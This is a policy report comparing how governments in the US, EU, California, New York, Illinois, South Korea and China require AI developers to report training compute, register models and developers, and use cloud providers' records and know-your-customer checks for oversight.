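President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, but officials feared they could help someone design a pathogen.

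Developers had to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. According to *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), the reports had to cover development plans, cybersecurity protections and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order did not oblige developers to run such tests, so a company that did little testing had few results to report.

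*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration began to implement the requirement at the end of January 2024. Companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials could not easily compare results across companies.

President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, writes that Trump counted the requirement among Biden's most "radical practices" and saw it as a threat to innovation and to the country's lead over China. According to Epoch AI's figures, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025. The order's main threshold may therefore not have covered any model released while the order was in force. The order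 could still have given officials early warning, because developers had to report their plans, and xAI was presumably training Grok-3 before the order ended.

### Notification and documentation in the EU

The EU's rules start at a much lower level of training compute. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give some of it to downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Smith and colleagues explain that the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, release date and licence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also ask about training and energy use. Developers of sufficiently open models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless their models pose what the AI Act calls systemic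 risk.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a page with the Act's text as amended in July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. For the 405-billion-parameter run above, the two weeks could begin before training does. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission receives evidence about compute without having to ask.

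A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and the Commission rejects arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model is below the threshold. A developer that objects to a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

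Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Fines for violations can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a modifier becomes a developer

Under the Commission's guidelines, the line between a firm that merely modifies a model and a developer lies at a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is

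(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A firm that continued to train all 405 billion parameters would reach the line after about 5.2 trillion tokens. If it used 10 billion tokens, a substantial amount for teaching a model a specialised task, it would need only

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²² FLOP,

or less than 0.1% of the original compute.

A modifier often does not know how much compute was used to train the original model. In that case the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier can therefore count as a developer after using less compute if the original developer keeps its figure secret. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a firm that knows this can use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it counts as a developer, ten times as much as a firm that does not.

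The rule exempts nearly everyone who makes ordinary modifications to a model. It also exempts dangerous modifications that take little compute, because compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that further training can remove a model's built-in safeguards, which normally takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

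### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and review it every year. They must also send the Office periodic summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models in-house.

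SB 53 does not require developers to disclose a model's training compute, so California relies on companies to recognise that the law covers them, whereas developers must notify the EU. CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concluded that the revenue and compute tests would together cover only xAI and OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because the duty depends on the compute a company actually used, and Epoch AI has no estimate for many of the newest models.

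An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was broader. According to CSIS, it covered models that cost at least $100 million in compute and distilled models that cost at least $5 million. Legislators probably added distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. In March 2026 they replaced these provisions with California's definitions. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for the developers it covers.

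Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same definition and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that SB 315 is the only American law that requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

The state penalties are small compared with the EU's. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists maximum penalties of $1 million in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company in California's upper tier, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

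Supporters of these laws value them mainly as a source of evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, backs mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. So far, the checking is weaker than the disclosure. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire outside evaluators, but removed it before the final vote. SB 53 now requires developers only to disclose whether they used any.

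### South Korea and the rest of the world

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and meet further criteria set by the government. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's lifetime and maintain a process for handling safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is to set the timing and other details of submission in a notice. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

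Few other governments receive comparable reports. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. They also judged that neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Mistral Large, which Epoch AI put at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be just over the EU's threshold but far below California's.

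The table below summarises the main reporting duties.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation | AI Office | On request |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Summary of training data | The public | On release |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice and supporting evidence | European Commission | Within two weeks |
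| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report on each new model | The public | On release |
| California SB 53 | The same developers, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework; risks from in-house use | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Yearly review; periodic summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; serious incidents | The public; the state | From January 2027 |
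| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | Safety framework; serious incidents | The public; the state | From January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of systems above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further criteria | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Set by ministry notice |

### The American pre-release framework of 2026

The US federal government returned to the subject after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, in April 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The trigger is therefore what a model can do, and training compute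 has no stated role.

Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to Axios reporting relayed by Techdirt. The government tests the model's cyber capabilities and shares the model with federal agencies and trusted companies. Open models are reportedly exempt. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

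The framework's details remain secret. In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August, and White House officials then briefed staff from leading AI companies on it but did not plan to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

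Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and makes the case in more detail in an August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concedes that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own, but argues that after seeing a competitor lose access to its market, a company can hardly treat a request as voluntary.

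The administration's answer is that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer is accurate, but it applies only to the section of the order it appears in, and the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers against Anthropic. A programme can be formally voluntary while the government has other ways to punish a company that doesn't join.

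The two cases from June and July support Conner's description of how the system worked then. They are weaker evidence of how it has worked since August, because the final framework might have limited or expanded officials' discretion. Others besides Trump's opponents make this criticism. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also describes an involuntary preapproval system, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

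The framework lets officials test a model themselves before the public can use it, which Biden's order did not. However, the public learns less from the framework than from the state laws, and a developer cannot tell from published criteria whether its model is covered.

### Does compute still track capability?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the amount of training compute no longer indicates what a model can do. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who contends that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that thresholds don't account for how people use a model after training. Developers can also make a model more capable by using more inference-time compute, the computation it performs while answering a request. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons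 for longer or makes many attempts.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe a technique that made Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. A model of that size would need roughly 420 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, about 27 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

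Software tools and scaffolding can have a similar effect by letting a model plan, use other programs and check its work. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Other gains depend on data the developer does not have. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

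None of the thresholds counts these gains. Ansari reviewed the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none of the three addresses inference. The Commission's guidelines count computation used to generate synthetic training data, but not computation used to respond to users' requests.

The models that a fixed threshold covers also change over time. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, so a rule written for a handful of models could soon cover hundreds. Meanwhile, better training methods allow capable models to stay below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later.

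Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, not as a way to decide what safety measures those models need. Erben and colleagues propose a framework for defining and updating the EU's threshold. Ansari calls it the most technically detailed defence of thresholds but notes that it too leaves the problem of inference unsolved. Much like Heim and Koessler, Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for screening models but cannot govern what happens after training.

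The defence seems right about the largest developers. A company whose training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP is almost certainly worth a regulator's attention, and having to file a notice is a small burden if the model is harmless. Goemans and colleagues point out that complex scaffolding can bring larger gains when the underlying model is already very capable, a reason to keep watching large training runs. The objection is stronger where a law treats everything below the threshold as safe. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, in 2024, he warned in his veto message of "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

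### Alternatives to compute

Lawmakers have tried or considered several other triggers.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Small but dangerous models; gains after training |
| Cost of training | Before or during training | The same, and its meaning shifts with chip prices |
| Developer's revenue | Each year | Well-funded developers with few sales |
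| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Number of users | After release | In-house use; copies of open-weight models |

A bill in Michigan would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous year. At the $2 rental price assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If prices halved, $5 million would buy twice as much compute, so the law would cover fewer models of a given size. Spending is also harder to define than compute for a company that owns its chips.

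Revenue is easy to verify from accounts and shows which developers can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. It works better as a second test alongside compute, as in California, where a developer with little revenue still has some duties. A revenue test also partly addresses the complaint that thresholds will cover hundreds of models, because a few large companies may train most of them and can reuse the same safety framework. Goemans and colleagues discuss regulating whole companies as well as individual models, which could cover improvements made after training.

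Capability tests come much closer to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. But test results depend on how hard the testers try. Goemans and colleagues write that developers cannot predict all the ways people will use their models, and might not always find the best scaffolding before release. A public test also gives developers a target to train for or stay below, but if the test is secret, like the American benchmark, they have to guess what it requires.

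Counting users would suit a law concerned with widespread effects, such as manipulation or dependence on a single provider. The EU includes the number of users among its criteria for designating a model, and presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the number is known only after release, and a harmless model could also reach the threshold.

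The EU's design looks the most robust of these. Training compute triggers an early notice, developers can contest the resulting classification, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission can also change the threshold as hardware and training methods improve, whereas the Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 provides only for an annual reassessment. However, the EU's design depends on officials finding dangerous models below the threshold, because the developers of those models have no duty to send a notice.

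### What the reports have revealed

The public has learned little from these reports so far. The Commerce Department did not publish what companies submitted under Executive Order 14110, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports contained anything the companies had not already disclosed. Notices to the European Commission are not public either. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but a list of names would not reveal how much compute each model used.

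The EU's training-data summaries should have revealed more, since developers must publish them. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), written by two advocates of open data, looked for the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had to publish for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models. All three companies released these models after the duty took effect in August 2025, and all had signed the code of practice that repeats it. Each had published only a short general description mentioning sources such as public internet data, licensed data and user data. The official template calls for much more, including ranges for the size of the data and the top 10% of internet domains by the volume of content collected.

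Open Future offers two explanations for the missing summaries. Companies may have been waiting for a competitor to publish first, since the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026. This explanation fits the timing. Alternatively, companies may have been reluctant to show that they all train on much the same material, which is plausible but untested, because only the missing summaries could confirm it. The episode shows how companies behaved before they faced fines, and they may have become more forthcoming since.

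Developers have published safety frameworks and reports on new models under California's SB 53, though it is hard to say how much of this is new. CSIS observes that only modest laws that mirror existing industry practice have passed, and many large developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. The law makes publication mandatory, so a company can no longer quietly stop. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents reported to it.

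## Registers of models, systems and developers

A register is an official list that officials can use to look up which models, systems or developers exist and who is responsible for them. Its keeper updates it, whereas a report to a government describes a model at one moment. A licence is stricter than a register, because a company needs it before starting an activity and the authorities can refuse or withdraw it. To join a register, a company normally only has to supply the required information. A register becomes more like a licence when a law bans companies from operating without an entry, as New York's will from January 2027.

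### A proposal for frontier models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep a register of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Officials would use it to monitor what these models can do and what risks they pose, to identify the models and companies that a rule applies to, and to gather evidence for new rules. Running the register would also build technical expertise inside government. McKernon and colleagues did not want to add a licensing requirement, because they thought safety tests and standards were too immature to enforce.

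A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if the model met any one of four conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data;
- at least 10¹² active parameters;
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it has demonstrably made such work easier.

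The separate conditions cover some models that a compute threshold alone would miss. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10¹⁴ training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it would be on the register only because of the amount of data it was trained on. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model released before 2024. The last condition would probably cover far more models now than they intended, since 10²³ FLOP is little compute for a general-purpose model and several models can help with cyberattacks.

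Each entry would identify the developer and an emergency contact, and give the model's name, release date and current status. It would list the number of parameters, the compute used in training and post-training, the hardware, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. It would also describe the architecture in general terms, which parts of the model are open, its main uses, its security and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers would have to submit the results of any tests they had run, but would not have to run new ones. Much of this is already in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, but a register would give officials the information before they knew what to ask for.

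McKernon and colleagues took many of these features from other industries.

| Feature of the proposed register | Example from another industry |
|---|---|
| A legally responsible company | Company registers, where each firm names an agent who can receive legal papers |
| One entry for closely related models | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets drugs that differ only in strength share an entry |
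| A statement of intended use | Registers of pesticides, chemicals and medical devices |
| Public and confidential parts | The EU's chemicals register publishes how a substance is classified but not how companies make it |
| Buyers who check for registration | US pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug |

The proposal leaves out inspections, an important feature of the strictest registers. In the United States, inspectors check what organisations report about the dangerous biological agents they hold, and nuclear regulators regularly inspect manufacturers. McKernon and colleagues mention audits only as something governments might add later, so at first officials would have to rely largely on what developers told them.

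To encourage compliance, governments would fine developers a percentage of turnover and forbid businesses to use a qualifying model that was not on the register. A phone maker, for example, would then demand proof of registration before building a model into its products. This could work well for models that companies sell, but a model used in-house has no buyer to check it, and developers need not register a model until they release it publicly. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can cause harm before release, and note that drug companies must register before clinical trials begin. They still chose public release because earlier registration would need much more government capacity. Leaving models unregistered until release is the plan's largest gap, given that leading companies keep their strongest models in-house.

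### China's filing system

China's system of AI filings, the largest described here, grew out of rules on algorithms. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide to Chinese AI law, explain that since March 2022 companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since January 2023 a similar duty has applied to "deep synthesis" software, which generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Companies that supply the technology to others must also file. According to McKernon and colleagues, a filing includes the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment, and is due within ten days of launch. They describe the system's main purpose as managing the effect of AI on public opinion, which helps explain why it requires less technical detail than their proposal.

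Generative AI services have a separate two-tier procedure, and providers apply through their local internet regulator. A service that passes the full procedure receives a national filing from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A product that only calls a model already on file, for example through a programming interface, just needs a local registration. As with algorithms, the duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

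By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a national filing and 955 products had a local registration, according to the CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). National filings rose by 66% in ten months, while local registrations more than doubled. Most of the growth in registered products over this period came from companies building on other companies' models. Western disclosure rules cover this part of the supply chain least.

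The CAC publishes the names of services that complete the procedure. In July 2026 it announced seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). A product must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its details page. Users can therefore find out which model a product uses, which is often impossible elsewhere. The label does not describe how the developer trained the model.

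These totals count services, so one developer's model can appear behind many entries, and they leave out in-house use and business software with no influence on public opinion. A recent enforcement campaign gives some idea of how much more AI there is in China. By July 2026 the CAC had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products for breaking rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), over six times the number of entries in both tiers at the end of October. It is unclear how many of those products should have been on the register, since the campaign also dealt with other violations, such as illegal content.

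### New York's register of developers

New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The RAISE Act requires this registration and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are exempt.

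New York's register covers companies rather than individual models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer to state its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years, while a publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more. The law does not require a list of models or any technical details, though the office that runs the register can require more information. The office must publish the names of registered developers but not their contact details.

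The register will probably be short. CSIS counted two companies that qualify under California's similar tests, and even if several times as many qualify under New York's law, officials could name most of them without a portal. The register gives officials a record of who owns each company and a person who has to answer their questions. The law also covers developing or operating a model in New York, so it applies to some companies before they release anything, unlike the proposal by McKernon and colleagues. But a registered developer does not have to file a new statement just because it has trained another model.

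The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. This is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered, although the state can impose other penalties. Developers must also share the cost of running the scheme.

The state is still hiring staff to run it. The responsible office, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

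### The EU's database and list

One of the two registers the AI Act provides for is a database of high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and the category includes some uses in education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. Suppliers will have to register these systems once the Act's high-risk duties apply. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues described the database as mainly a directory of contacts, because the Act covers risk assessments, activity logs and security through separate duties.

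The database is of limited use for tracking general-purpose models because its entries are for systems. If 50 exam-marking products ran on the same model, the database would have an entry for each product but none for the model. A fault in the model could affect all 50, but officials could use the database to find those products only if the entries happened to name the model.

The other register is the public list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must keep. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first list and does not specify what each entry should contain. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to guidelines on the Act's scope but not to a list, so it is unclear whether one has been published. Even a bare list of names would let outsiders compare it with Epoch AI's estimates of which models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and ask about any differences.

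### What public-sector registers reveal

Governments have more experience with registers of the AI they use themselves. New York City ordered its agencies to report their algorithmic tools in 2019, and Amsterdam and Helsinki were also early to set up public registers. National registers are still uncommon. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had a mandatory repository of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

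Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers and similar inventories covering 72 countries. They reduced the registers' questions to 23 common fields and checked which fields each register had and how often agencies filled them in. Every register had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most had a field for a description. Only the US inventory had a field for how to appeal against a decision, and only the Dutch and US registers had one for risks.

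A register's schema, the set of fields it contains, limits what anyone can learn from it. If there is no field for appeals, a citizen cannot find out from the register how to challenge a decision, however carefully officials complete the form. Das and Guha distinguish missing fields from fields that officials leave blank. Missing fields require a redesign of the form, while blank ones call for better enforcement or clearer instructions.

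The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields that Das and Guha looked for, but agencies completed only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's had only five, but all were complete. A typical US record contained about 11 or 12 completed fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine one. A low completion rate alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer a shorter form.

The rules on what to include also affect the results. In Mexico's register, 97.5% of systems with a known status were in operation, whereas in Colombia's, 65.5% were still in development. The two registers may have different rules about unfinished projects, so the gap does not necessarily mean that Mexico's government is further ahead with AI.

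Das and Guha also compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a repository that covers many European countries. If the registers and the repository were both nearly complete, most systems would appear in both.

| Country | Records in national register | Records in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed in both | Share of all distinct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 24.5% |
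| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 9.3% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2.3% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 0.5% |

The true overlap could be larger, because Das and Guha counted only matches they could confirm, and the same system can have different names in two sources. Even so, each source had more than 130 British records and only six matched, so probably neither is close to complete.

A legal duty to disclose AI use helps, but it does not ensure that disclosures are complete or clear. Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 such agencies in November 2025 and found no statement for 72 of them, or 42%. All the statements they found mentioned compliance with regulations, but only 41% defined AI.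 Without a definition, a reader cannot tell whether an agency that reports no use of AI has counted the chatbot in its office software.

Das and Guha recommend a small core of shared fields, such as a system identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of development and the date of the last update. Governments could then add modules on subjects such as risk, procurement and appeals. The name and version of the underlying general-purpose model would be a sensible addition to the core, because officials could then find every public service affected by a fault in that model. China's labelling rule suggests that product makers can supply this information.

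### Objections and remedies

Entries go out of date quickly. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring developers to confirm or correct theirs twice a year. They considered annual updates too slow, and thought that the quarterly reports proposed by the US Commerce Department in 2024 would burden developers without revealing much more. But a leading model can have a successor within six months. New York requires a new statement every two years and whenever the reported information changes materially. For models, requiring an update after each material change would probably do more to keep entries current than shortening the fixed interval.

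Deciding when a changed model becomes a new one is also hard. GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 there were at least 50. McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers group related models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the most capable earlier version by about 20% in parameters, compute, training data or a measure of dangerous capabilities. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the version's name. After two years, any new model would have to start a new family.

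This would save a lot of paperwork, but it has a loophole. If each version used 15% more compute than the last, none would need a full entry, yet after five versions compute use would have about doubled (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last full entry. Only the capability measure would detect gains from better tools or longer reasoning, and McKernon and colleagues concede that reliable tests of capability did not yet exist.

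Developers' main objection is likely to be the risk to trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would let only approved officials read the entries, but would let the public check whether a particular model was registered. They add that details such as the location of hardware could help saboteurs. Both risks are good reasons to keep architecture, data sources and security measures confidential, but not to hide a model's name, release date or developer, which customers usually know already. McKernon and colleagues also argue that a private register would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny. The time saved does not seem worth the loss of scrutiny, since outsiders such as Epoch AI can often spot an implausible figure.

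The most serious danger is that officials will mistake a register for a complete list. They can reduce this risk by publishing the rules for inclusion and comparing entries with independent sources, as Das and Guha did. Released models have plenty of such sources, including product pages, test results and customers, but an unannounced model may appear in none of them.

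## Records held by cloud providers and chip makers

Compute providers bill developers for the chips they rent, so these providers hold records of large training runs even when a developer leaves the model off a register. Governments could use these records to check developers' reports, or to find a large customer that has reported nothing.

### What providers record

Lennart Heim and seven co-authors interviewed six compute providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers already collect most of the information in the table below, for purposes such as billing, maintenance and fraud detection.

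| Subject | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do |
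| Work in progress | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

Providers do not access their customers' code and data unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the cluster running. A provider may therefore know that a customer used 20,000 chips for two months but not whether the result was a chatbot or a model of proteins. This makes it harder to apply rules that depend on the training data. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models, and billing records could not have shown which of the order's two thresholds applied.

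Heim and his co-authors propose four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft, though their current defences would probably not stop skilled hackers working for a state. As record-keepers, they would keep usage data so that investigators could trace a harmful model to the company that trained it. As verifiers, they would check who a customer is, whether it is training or running a model, and how much compute it uses. As enforcers, they could refuse to supply chips for a large training run until the customer proved it had notified the government.

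Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding. Providers can easily suspend an account, but they cannot block a particular model without examining the customer's code or data. Heim and his co-authors also want formal rules on when a provider may cut a customer off, and a process for appeals.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for American compute providers, which at the time could rent out advanced chips without verifying a customer's identity. The duty would apply above a set amount of compute, initially about as much as developers had used to train leading models such as GPT-4, and most cloud customers would stay far below that threshold.

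A customer above the threshold would supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of its directors and senior managers. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for usage that did not fit the answer. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, for instance because they were under US export restrictions or the source of their money was unclear.

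Banking history suggests that such a duty needs enforcement. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but Egan and Heim expect far lower costs for a compute scheme because it would cover few customers, and providers may already vet buyers who place orders worth tens of millions of dollars.

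Egan and Heim also want providers to warn each other about suspicious customers, but they ask the US authorities to publish guidance first, because competitors that exchange customer information may breach antitrust law. The authorities have set a precedent by saying that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats.

### Counting chip-hours

A provider can convert its billing records into an estimate of compute. For an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, one hour of use comes to

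(989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 7 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 H100s would reach it in 29 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. For this customer, the first would come after 3.5 million chip-hours, or about 15 days, and the second after 5.6 million, or about 23 days. The provider would complete its identity checks before the customer reached the threshold, or else cut off access.

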